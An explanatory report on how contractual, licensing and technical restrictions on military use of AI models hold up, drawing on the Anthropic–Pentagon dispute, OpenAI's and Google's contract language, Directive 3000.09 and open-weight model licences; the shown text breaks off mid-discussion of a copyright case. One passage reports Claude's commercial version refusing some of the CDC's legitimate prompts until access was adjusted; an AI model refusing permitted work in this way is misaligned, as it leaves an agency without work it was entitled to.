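# How well contractual and licensing bans on military use of AI hold up

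## Kinds of ban, and what it means for one to hold

A developer of artificial intelligence may forbid its customers to use a model in weapons, in surveillance or for any military purpose at all. Such a term is a *use restriction*, which forbids certain uses of a product that the customer is otherwise entitled to use. Commercial suppliers often set such terms, for example by limiting the countries or industries in which a buyer may use a technology, as Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out. The military case is harder because the customer is a government, which makes the laws that the contract refers to, often runs the model on networks closed to the supplier, and can punish a supplier that refuses.

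On the record up to late 2026, these bans hold only in part. A company that puts its ban into a contract, keeps some technical control over its model and accepts the loss of the customer can sometimes keep that model out of a particular use. It can rarely prevent the use altogether, because the government can usually buy from someone else. Negotiating a ban has also become harder. In January 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which also calls itself the Department of War) ordered that its contracts for AI services include an "any lawful use" term, which lets the customer use a system for anything the law allows. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to drop two restrictions, and the government responded with supply-chain-risk designations, formal findings that let an agency exclude a supplier's products on security grounds. The U.S. District Court for the Northern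 District of California, a trial court, rejected one designation in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A month later, an appeals court ruled for the government in a parallel case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises.

### Five instruments

A company's "red line" can take at least five forms, which differ a good deal in legal force.

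| Instrument | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published principle | The company's leadership | No customer | The company, at any time |
| Usage policy | The supplier | Customers whose contract or terms of service include it | The supplier, as far as the contract allows |
| Licence clause on an open-weight model | The developer | Whoever accepts the licence | The developer, for new releases |
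| Negotiated contract term | Supplier and customer together | The parties that sign | Both parties, though a government may hold extra powers |
| Technical safeguard | The supplier's engineers | Nobody in law; it acts on requests to the model | Whoever controls the software |

In a published principle, a company states what it intends. The best-known example is Google's AI principles, issued in 2018 and since rewritten. Customers never agree to these principles, so they cannot breach them. A company's contracts can also differ from its principles. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini model for "all lawful use". A spokesperson said at the time that the company remained committed to a consensus against domestic mass surveillance, and against autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". Critics replied that the language behind such commitments has no legal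 force, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*.

A usage policy is the supplier's list of forbidden uses, and the contract or the terms of service make it binding. How much it matters to a government depends on how the government buys. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman describes the main American routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). An agency that buys AI as ordinary commercial software starts from the vendor's standard terms, including the usage policy, and the vendor has to agree to anything broader. Commercial terms also usually prevail when AI is added as an upgrade to an existing software agreement, because changing one term means reopening the whole deal. An agency that orders under a master agreement of the General Services Administration, a central federal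 buyer, gets the terms that the GSA negotiated. A supplier's policy can also differ between customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 the version covering the Pentagon's use of Claude allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

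An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer can write a use restriction into the licence, called a *behavioural-use clause*. Meta's licence for its Llama models is the main example involving military use. The developer can change the terms for new releases, but copies already downloaded will keep working whatever it later decides.

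Negotiated contract terms tend to appear where an agency uses a slower procedure that allows tailored terms, or an "other transaction", an agreement outside the main federal procurement rules in which nearly everything is negotiable. In 2025 the Pentagon used other transactions for agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Negotiated terms may amount to a real ban or something close to a permission. OpenAI's published contract language allows the Pentagon to use its system "for all lawful purposes" and then refers to existing laws and directives on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic wanted exceptions that would bar two uses even where the government considered them lawful. The government has more power than the supplier once they have signed. Under the ordinary procurement rules, it can end a contract for its own convenience and direct changes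 to the work, as Tillipman explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026).

The last instrument is software. A supplier can train a model to refuse certain requests, and can add filters and classifiers that flag or block others. Together these make up the *safety stack*. It can stop a use before it happens, whereas a contract mostly offers a remedy afterwards. But it can also block uses that nobody meant to ban. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, until Anthropic and its partners worked out access that suited the agency's mission.

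AI companies and the government also bargain over who controls the safety stack. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, while Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit show that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", as Biddle reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). If OpenAI's safety stack blocks a lawful request, either the deal's permission for lawful use or the company's discretion has to take precedence, and OpenAI has not published the language that would decide which.

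### From developer to operator

A model seldom goes directly from the company that trained it to the soldier or analyst who uses it. The developer supplies a cloud host, which runs the model on its own servers, or a prime contractor, which contracts directly with the government and brings in other suppliers. The host or contractor then supplies an agency, where an operator types the request or runs the system that sends it. Claude reached the Pentagon through partner platforms, and other defence contractors built it into their own products. The US military reportedly used Claude through the data company Palantir during an operation in Venezuela in January 2026, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). Palantir is also the main channel through which Anthropic's models reach the British Ministry of Defence, Rosen notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance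 failures*.

Each instrument applies at a different point in this chain. A principle applies at the start, when the developer decides whether to bid for the work. A usage policy applies between the developer and its direct customer. To reach further it needs *flow-down*, meaning that each party passes the same term on to the next. Without flow-down, an agency may use the model under terms the developer never wrote. The developer may also lack *privity*, the direct contractual relationship that a company normally needs in order to sue for breach. Negotiated terms have the same limit. Where an integrator such as Palantir stands between the developer and the government, their agreement may not fully determine how the model is used in the field, because a separate commercial agreement between the developer and the integrator may govern that use.

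A behavioural-use clause may involve no intermediary between the developer and the licensee, since an agency or its contractor can download the weights directly. The developer then has a licensee, but it doesn't control the host and may not know who the user is.

Technical safeguards act wherever the model runs, which favours the developer if the model is in its own cloud and the agency if it is on a classified network. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a monitor that assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The supplier can still shape the model's behaviour whenever it delivers an update. In an April 2026 order quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), an appeals court cited the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic for regular updates to a model with built-in safeguards. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty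 in Military AI* (2026) uses the term "supplier boundary control" for the risk that a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal of service will change what a sovereign military can do. For Claude, this risk seems to apply more to future versions than to the installed one, since the government no longer disputes that Anthropic lacks backdoor access to a deployed model.

### Five tests

For a ban to hold in practice, five things have to be true.

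1. The ban covers the use at issue. Much depends on drafting. A ban on fully autonomous weapons does not reach a model that proposes targets for a human officer to approve, and Rosen observes that militaries already use AI to generate targets in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran.
2. Someone can enforce it. This takes a party with the legal right to act and a court or procedure in which to do so.
3. The supplier can detect a breach, through its own monitoring, an audit, or failing those a leak to the press.
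4. A sanction follows. The supplier may cut off service or claim damages, and either has to cost the customer something.
5. The ban survives pressure, whether from the customer, from rivals with looser terms or from the company's own managers.

A ban can do well on one of these and badly on another. Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon named two uses fairly directly, and the company kept them under very heavy pressure. Yet the court described them as "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic could not enforce by technical means, and found that the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model. Even the wording left room for argument, because the two sides had disagreed about military uses that the Pentagon considered permitted under the existing policy. A working safety stack can make up for some weaknesses, since a filter can block a request without a lawsuit. But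 it does not stop uses that its designers failed to foresee, and it lasts only as long as the supplier controls it.

Suppliers may soon face pressure from general rules as well as individual deals. A draft clause from the General Services Administration would stop AI systems in civilian agencies from refusing work because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". *The End of the Foundation Model Era* describes federal rules in development that would require vendors to grant irrevocable rights for lawful government use.

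### One supplier's model, or the use itself

A supplier's ban aims directly at keeping that company's model out of a particular use. It can prevent the use itself only if the customer has no good alternative. Much of the public argument about these bans fails to distinguish between these two results.

Governments generally have alternative suppliers. OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement within hours of the action against Anthropic. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to bring AI into military work, continued after Google withdrew. The Maven Smart System, supplied by Palantir, later ran Claude, which reportedly generated proposed targets in the 2026 war with Iran. According to court filings that surfaced in June, a government version of xAI's Grok also supported operations in that war from inside the same system. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff to expect at least one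 competitor that would do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

Still, replacement takes time and money. Toh and Mullins write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that in October 2026 it remained unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute for Claude, and that the military was reportedly struggling to remove it from critical systems. A refusal can therefore delay a use or lower its quality, and the delay might be long if every leading developer also refused.

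Whether a ban must prevent an activity or only keep the developer's model out of it depends on the reason for the ban. Anthropic considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and keeping Claude out of the weapon addresses that concern, though only for Claude. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". Keeping Claude out of surveillance does not protect the people being watched if a rival's model is used instead.

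The distinction matters for the government's side too. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* accepts that a company may decline the government's business. It objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations", because officials, unlike vendors, answer to the public for how a war is fought. This argument is serious, and it is strongest where a supplier could interrupt an operation under way. It is much weaker where the supplier states its limits before the sale and the agency remains free to buy elsewhere.

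### Why private terms carry so much weight

Suppliers' usage policies matter in the United States because statutes settle little about what the military may do with AI. The Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act limit government surveillance regardless of any contract, but Congress did not write the surveillance act with present AI in mind. The main American rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is a Pentagon policy that the Pentagon can revise. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but has never clearly defined the phrase. Tillipman calls the resulting arrangement "regulation by contract" and objects that bilateral deals bind only their signatories and lack the public deliberation and durability of a statute.

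In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the human-judgment standard into law, require that operators be able to intervene in or stop a system, and prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A committee draft must clear several more steps to become law. In late October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to put robust guardrails into that year's bill.

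The European Union's broad AI Act exempts systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a private company runs them (Article 2(3), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). The official reasons, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, are that the EU treaties treat defence policy separately and that public international law is better suited to military activity. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act probably still covers the civilian side of a dual-purpose product. The limits of the exemption are hard to determine in practice, and a contributor to Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, expects particular difficulty in distinguishing national security, which is exempt, from ordinary public security, which is not.

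## What the clauses forbid

A use restriction can only stop uses that its wording covers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all said publicly, in similar language, that they oppose mass domestic surveillance and weapons that act without enough human control. But the terms they offered the Pentagon, or signed with it, differ much more.

None of the three texts is fully public. OpenAI has released excerpts of its contract. Google confirmed its deal, The Next Web reported, but the full details remain classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. The wording in circulation comes from the news outlet The Information. Outsiders know Anthropic's usage policy for defence customers mainly through a court order, which describes the two contested restrictions without reproducing the policy. An unpublished definition in any of these documents could change how the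 known parts apply.

### Three sets of terms

Anthropic's terms for the partner companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to a filing quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The terms allowed intelligence and cyber work, but these two prohibitions applied even to lawful uses. In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, and officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction so that the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors would have Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the other restrictions but kept these two prohibitions.

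The company did offer some flexibility. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a red line. Michael described this as an "approval role" in operational decisions. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy. Even so, Michael's complaint reflects a real problem with a flat ban. The ban will sometimes rule out a use that both sides would accept, and someone must then decide whether to make an exception, possibly during an operation. A military has good reason not to want a vendor making that decision.

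The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) instead let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", with limits taken from existing rules. The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", or take over other high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules. In intelligence work, the Pentagon must handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment (which restricts searches), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and Executive Order 12333 (which governs American intelligence agencies). The contract rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of U.S. persons' private information, but adds "as consistent with these authorities". The Pentagon may not use the system for domestic law enforcement except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus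 Act (which restricts the use of troops as police) and other law.

The February wording generally allows whatever the law and Pentagon policy allow, though it gives OpenAI a contractual ground for ending the deal if the Pentagon breaks those rules. The published red lines are broader. One is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", with no exception for weapons that Pentagon policy permits.

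On March 2, after heavy criticism, OpenAI announced additions to the agreement. They bar anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans and other U.S. persons, again "consistent with applicable laws". They also state the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the purchase or use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI also said it had received an assurance that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services without a new agreement.

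The assurance about the NSA is not in either of the two sentences that OpenAI presented as new contract language. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, said in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* that he did not believe the contract contained it. Carson co-founded a political fundraising group that takes money from Anthropic, and The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so neither is a neutral observer. But OpenAI could settle the point by publishing the clause, if it exists.

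According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026), Google's contract extends an earlier agreement to classified networks and permits "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that there are two purposes the system is "not intended for" and "should not be used for". One is domestic mass surveillance, and the other is autonomous weapons, expressly including target selection. The sentence ends with the qualification "without appropriate human oversight and control". The contract also "does not confer any right to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*.

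### What "any lawful use" permits

A supplier that accepts an "any lawful use" term adds no prohibition of its own. The remaining protection depends on which laws apply and who can change them. Courts interpret the Fourth Amendment, and Congress can amend the surveillance act. But a president can rewrite Executive Order 12333 without Congress, and the Pentagon writes its own directives. A contract that refers to all four therefore has some fairly firm limits and others that the customer can change.

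In practice, the government's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, and outsiders may find it hard to challenge them. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by anonymous contributors who consulted a national security lawyer, gives a historical example. Under George W. Bush, government lawyers asserted that the president could authorise the mass collection of telephone and internet records without warrants. Justice Department officials threatened to resign over it. The programme later moved under the supervision of the surveillance court, and Congress eventually ended it. *All Lawful Use* adds that courts have generally declined to hear cases testing the claim that presidents have inherent power over foreign intelligence. A supplier bound by an "any lawful use" term could have objected to the Bush programme only by arguing that the government was wrong about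 its own powers.

The government's case for the term doesn't depend on trusting all of its lawyers, because Congress and the courts have a public mandate to limit the military and a vendor has none. In his memorandum on Anthropic, Michael objected to terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". An officer who uses several companies' models would also have to know each company's private rules, and a vendor might interpret an imprecise term such as "mass surveillance" differently from the user. The Pentagon's position, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, is that responsibility for lawful use belongs to "the human operator and the chain of command, not within the software itself".

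This seems right where legislators have considered a practice and decided to allow it. It is less convincing where a practice is lawful mainly because nobody has legislated about it. That is largely the case for the two disputed uses, since the main rule on autonomous weapons is an internal policy and the law on purchased data has a large gap.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 sets conditions on the design, testing and approval of autonomous weapons but does not ban them. When the Pentagon issued the current version in 2023, defense official Michael Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

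The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires the weapons it covers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" and to undergo realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further input from an operator. Operators must have controls they can understand, including a clear way to switch functions off, and lawyers must review the weapon before the military acquires it.

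Some autonomous weapons also need special approval. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries must approve the weapon before formal development begins and again before the military puts it into use, with one of the under secretaries different the second time. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The deputy secretary can waive this senior review for "urgent military need". Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, but the human-judgment standard remains Pentagon policy.

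Whether a weapon needs senior review depends on what the operator selects. The glossary of *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank.

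| What the human does | How the directive treats the system | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Selects a particular tank formation, which a drone then tracks and attacks | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Approves an area and a type of vehicle, leaving the drone to find and choose the targets | Autonomous weapon | Yes, unless waived or already approved |
| Supervises a system that shoots down missiles attacking a staffed base | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon for local defence | No |
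| Reads a list of proposed targets from software that is not part of a weapon | Outside the directive | No |

The last row is important for language models, which militaries have so far used mostly for analysis and planning. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", as well as cyber capabilities and unarmed vehicles. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon should update its definition so that the whole software-driven process from finding a target to striking it counts as a weapon system. Until it does, a model could greatly influence whom the military attacks without falling under the directive.

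The directive also does not require a human to approve each attack. The Pentagon told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but this is hard to reconcile with a definition of autonomous weapons as systems that operate without further human intervention. A human does have to design, authorise and activate the system, but if "in the loop" means only that, it rules out very little.

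Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase "appropriate levels" from the 2012 version instead of clarifying it. The American government has defended the vagueness, calling "appropriate" a "flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. This is partly reasonable, since a ship's defence against incoming missiles may leave no time for a person to approve each shot. But the vagueness also lets the institution that wants to use a weapon decide how much human judgment that weapon needs.

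The standard may also change soon. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk, and asked what Hegseth would do if the revision shortened testing or curtailed human judgment. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

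### The wording that decides coverage

A flat prohibition like Anthropic's would not change if the directive were updated, because it does not refer to Pentagon policy. The effect on OpenAI's limits is disputed. The company says its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so that later changes cannot loosen the limits. Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, said the company meant the law in force when the parties signed.

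Astral Codex Ten's contributors reply that contract lawyers do not normally read such language that way. The opening permission for "all lawful purposes" has no date, and in their view the later clauses do not automatically override it. The lawyer they consulted agreed.

The published excerpts mostly support the critics. Their only explicit date is in a sentence about testing, which cites the January 25, 2023 version of the directive. The sentence on human control refers only to "Department policy", with no date. Going by the excerpts alone, the testing requirement looks fixed, while the human-control requirement appears to change with policy. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that the dated reference shows the parties meant the 2023 version throughout, and unpublished terms might confirm it.

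Another problem with the human-control sentence is that it applies only where some rule "requires human control". The directive uses the term "human judgment" instead and lets the Pentagon decide how much is appropriate. If no rule requires human control of a given weapon, the sentence does not prohibit anything.

The main clause of Google's contract may not prohibit anything. It uses "should", which usually signals a recommendation, where contract drafters normally use "shall" or "will" for an obligation. Its other phrase, "not intended for", describes a purpose. Google could argue that the clause carries some legal weight because both parties "agree" to it, but the denial of any veto over lawful decisions makes that harder. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called it "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", Axios reported. That is a fair description of the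 published words, though without the full contract it may go slightly too far.

The phrase about human oversight in Google's sentence is also ambiguous, which a comma or a second sentence would have prevented. It may apply only to autonomous weapons, or it may also allow domestic mass surveillance with appropriate human oversight. Nearly every surveillance programme has human supervisors, so the second reading would leave almost nothing of the surveillance limit.

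The effect of OpenAI's additions depends heavily on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that the word "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card". Intelligence agencies that collect foreign communications also pick up many messages from Americans, which they call "incidental" collection. The government maintains that it may keep this data and later search it for particular people. In 2013 a senator asked James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "Not wittingly". Documents leaked by Edward Snowden soon showed that the NSA routinely did.

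The qualifier also has a legitimate purpose. Internet traffic isn't cleanly split between foreign and domestic, so analysts often can't tell beforehand whose messages they will pick up. Much ordinary foreign intelligence work would breach a contract that banned every use involving Americans' data. Anthropic avoided this problem with the word "mass", which restricts surveillance by its scale instead of its motive. Scale is probably easier to establish from records than intention, although no public text gives the number of people at which surveillance becomes "mass".

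The three surveillance terms also protect different people. Anthropic's covers Americans, apparently wherever they are. OpenAI's covers "U.S. persons and nationals", which includes permanent residents, but only against "domestic" surveillance, so it might not protect an American living in Berlin. Google's is limited only by the word "domestic", so it could cover a foreign student in Boston. None of them protects foreigners abroad, so a company's "red line" on surveillance is not a promise to them. American law also leaves them largely open to surveillance by American agencies. Their exclusion is unsurprising in a Pentagon contract, since watching foreign adversaries is part of the Pentagon's job. The autonomous-weapons terms are not limited by nationality.

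### Profiling Americans from purchased location data

American law restricts the government more when it demands data than when it buys data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get historical location records from a phone company. Data brokers sell similar information, much of it gathered by phone apps, to anyone who pays. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency bought access to Americans' GPS coordinates without a warrant, and the Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's lawyers had approved the practice. An official 2022 report, since declassified, also covers purchases of commercial data by the Pentagon and other agencies.

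Agencies could already search a large database for a name, but they could not afford to have people read everything in it. A language model can read the whole database and combine small clues. *All Lawful Use* suggests that an agency could use one to assign every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score, and argues that current law permits this if the agency buys the data from a willing seller.

Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of phone location records for an American city. An analyst asks a model to work out where each phone's owner lives, which protests and places of worship they attended, and whom they met, and to write a profile of each person.

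Anthropic's terms would forbid this because it is mass surveillance of Americans in the ordinary sense of the words, whether or not the purchase was legal. That would be less certain if the analyst profiled only a dozen people, since that might not count as "mass".

OpenAI's February wording would probably have allowed the project. It tied the ban on "unconstrained monitoring" to legal authorities that the Pentagon's lawyers already believed permitted such purchases. When a member of the public asked Mulligan whether the Pentagon could analyse commercial data at scale under the contract, she replied that it had "no legal authority to do this". Her answer conflicts with the Defense Intelligence Agency's purchases, at least as the Pentagon reads the law. OpenAI also argued that the Pentagon regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans to do it. Critics say, however, that officials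 use the phrase "mass domestic surveillance" more narrowly than most people do. Officials may not apply it to building a huge database, so long as they search it for particular people.

The March additions change the answer because they mention purchased data and prohibit deliberate tracking, which is what the analyst is doing. Carson doubts that the Pentagon would count building dossiers from commercial and federal databases as "surveillance", and the published text defines neither that word nor "tracking". His concern is reasonable, but the Pentagon would need a strained reading to fit this project within the contract. It could more easily justify a variant in which the office buys worldwide data to look for foreign agents and the model profiles thousands of Americans along the way, because officials could call those profiles incidental. They could also argue that the words "consistent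 with applicable laws" limit the new prohibition to surveillance that was already illegal, which would reopen the gap the additions were meant to close.

If it is binding, the assurance about intelligence agencies would help here by excluding the Defense Intelligence Agency, which has bought Americans' location data, but it would not exclude other Pentagon offices.

Under Google's reported terms, the system "should not be used for" the project. But if the Pentagon's lawyers consider the purchase and analysis lawful, the project also falls within "any lawful government purpose", and Google has no right to veto it. The clause would give Google grounds to complain but perhaps little else.

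### A drone that selects targets in an approved area

Suppose a commander marks a square ten kilometres wide on a map and authorises a drone to attack enemy armoured vehicles inside it for two hours. The drone, directed by an AI model, finds the vehicles, selects which to attack and fires without further human approval.

The commander has approved a general type of target, so under the directive this is an autonomous weapon. It would normally need senior review before development and again before use. The limits on time and area help it meet the directive's requirement that a weapon stay within the bounds the commander intended. If the weapon passed its tests and the officials approved it, Pentagon policy would allow the attack.

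Anthropic's terms would most likely forbid it, because a machine that picks its own targets and kills the people inside them is engaged in "lethal autonomous warfare" on any ordinary reading. The Pentagon could reply that a human made the lethal decision by approving the square. That reply would be stronger if the underlying text barred only "fully" autonomous weapons, the phrase the Arms Control Association uses for the same safeguard. The two sides were exchanging draft language as late as March 2026, and the inclusion of the word "fully" could have decided cases like this one.

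Google's clause comes closest to naming the function involved, because it mentions target selection. The directive defines target selection as identifying a particular target, or a specific group of targets, to attack, which this drone does by itself. But the clause applies only when "appropriate human oversight and control" is missing, and the commander's approval of the area may or may not meet that condition. Even if Google thinks it doesn't, the company has no right to stop an attack that the Pentagon considers lawful.

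OpenAI's contract wording would probably allow the attack if the directive's conditions were met. The model appears to direct the drone independently, but the contract forbids this only where some rule requires human control. The directive permits the weapon after review.

OpenAI nevertheless denies that the Pentagon could use its models to power autonomous weapons. The contract covers only models in the cloud, and OpenAI's main argument is that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. *All Lawful Use* answers that a model in a data centre can steer a drone over a communications link, much as remote human pilots already do.

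The critics are right that this is possible. OpenAI's argument is stronger in practice, because an enemy can jam the link, and a drone that depends on a distant server may then fail. The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of weapon failure. The restriction to the cloud may therefore keep OpenAI's models out of many weapons meant for use against a capable enemy, but may do much less where the link is secure. The company and the Pentagon could also change this deployment arrangement in a later agreement.

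## Licences on downloadable models

OpenAI can keep its models off a drone by refusing to release the weights. The developer of an open-weight model has given up that option and relies mainly on the licence, particularly any behavioural-use clause. Such clauses may deter companies with careful lawyers, but no developer seems to have gone to court over one. The best-known military ban, in the licence for Meta's Llama models, did not stop researchers linked to the Chinese military from using them.

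### How a behavioural-use clause works

A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise infringe the owner's rights. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) proposed using that permission to control what people do with AI. They argued that companies' ethical guidelines are not directly enforceable and legislation is slow, whereas a developer can attach a licence to a model immediately. Most of the group belonged to the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) initiative, which promotes such licences.

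The developer grants the right to copy, run and modify the model on condition that the user avoids a list of forbidden uses. A flow-down term requires anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, to attach the same list. If a user breaks the terms, the licence ends and the user no longer has permission to copy the model. The developer can then sue for breach of contract, copyright infringement, or both.

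If a model's licence bans military use, a contractor that retrains the model for battlefield logistics breaches the licence by doing that work. If the contractor then gives the model to a defence ministry, the ministry receives a copy that the contractor had no right to pass on. The developer can act against both only if it holds rights in the model that bind people it has never dealt with. Whether developers hold such rights is the main legal dispute about these licences.

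The restrictions can reflect a model's weaknesses as well as its developer's ethics. Contractor and colleagues drafted a sample clause that forbids using an image-recognition model in law enforcement, security or surveillance because it performs badly in poor light. Anthropic similarly argued that Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare.

### How many licences restrict military use

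*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) counted licences on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. In January 2024, 41,700 of the site's 174,163 licensed model repositories (24%) used a RAIL licence, up from 1% in September 2022. Much of the growth came from the image generator Stable Diffusion and models derived from it. Another 3,566 repositories used Meta's Llama 2 licence, which also has behavioural-use clauses.

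The researchers then read seven licences closely. Two of the researchers independently coded the 77 clauses, which the team grouped into 22 types of restriction. Almost all the licences prohibit discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. By this classification, only three restrict military use: the Llama 2 licence, the ImpACT licences of the Allen Institute for AI, and the licence for GRID, a robotics platform. Their restrictions cover deploying weapons, building or improving them, and military surveillance, though not every licence covers all three.

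Three out of seven is not a reliable rate, because the researchers chose prominent licences rather than a random sample. The repository counts are more informative. The two "OpenRAIL" licences in the sample belong to the most popular family, and neither has a military clause. The Llama 2 licence covered only about 2% of licensed repositories. So the rapid spread of behavioural-use clauses did not bring a similar spread of military bans. A general clause against breaking the law does not prohibit most military uses, because they are lawful.

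A later survey, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller share. It examined 1.7 million models on the same site, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Licences with behavioural-use clauses accounted for 12.1% and ordinary open-source licences for 61.5%. The number of restricted models had grown, but much more slowly than the number of unrestricted ones.

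The same team ran a public website where developers could build a licence from a menu of clauses. Users created 308 licences in fourteen months and relatively rarely chose clauses on warfare, injury and death. The researchers suspected this was because users thought generative models were unlikely to lead to these outcomes, not because they thought the outcomes were less harmful. That belief would be harder to hold now that Claude has reportedly generated proposed targets in a war.

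Developers who want to call their release "open source" cannot include a military ban. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) forbids licences from excluding any "field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. A separate rule forbids discrimination against persons or groups. The initiative says it wants the widest possible range of people to contribute, and that it wrote the rule on fields of use mainly to stop licences from shutting out business. Neither explanation mentions armed forces, but the wording is general enough to protect them.

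Use restrictions also make software harder to combine. A typical AI system contains components from many authors, and a developer who combines several restricted ones will probably have to follow the strictest terms. Some older open-source licences may be incompatible with behavioural-use clauses. These problems concern software sharing and do not show that a military ban is wrong. Users can also interpret vague bans in their own favour. Contractor and colleagues cite a well-known licence requiring that "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil", and remark that most users can convince themselves they are not doing evil.

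### Conditions and covenants

Even when a developer clearly owns what it licenses, the remedy for a breach depends on the kind of term the user broke. A *condition* limits the permission itself, so a user who ignores it is acting without permission and infringes copyright. A *covenant* is a promise that accompanies the permission. A user who breaks one still has the permission, so the owner can sue only for breach of contract.

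This distinction decided *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a Federal Circuit case about model-train software. Robert Jacobsen managed a project whose contributors wrote DecoderPro, a free program for configuring the chips that control the trains. Its licence let anyone copy, modify and distribute the program "provided that" they marked their changes and met certain other terms. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing program that contained files from DecoderPro but left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and any description of its changes.

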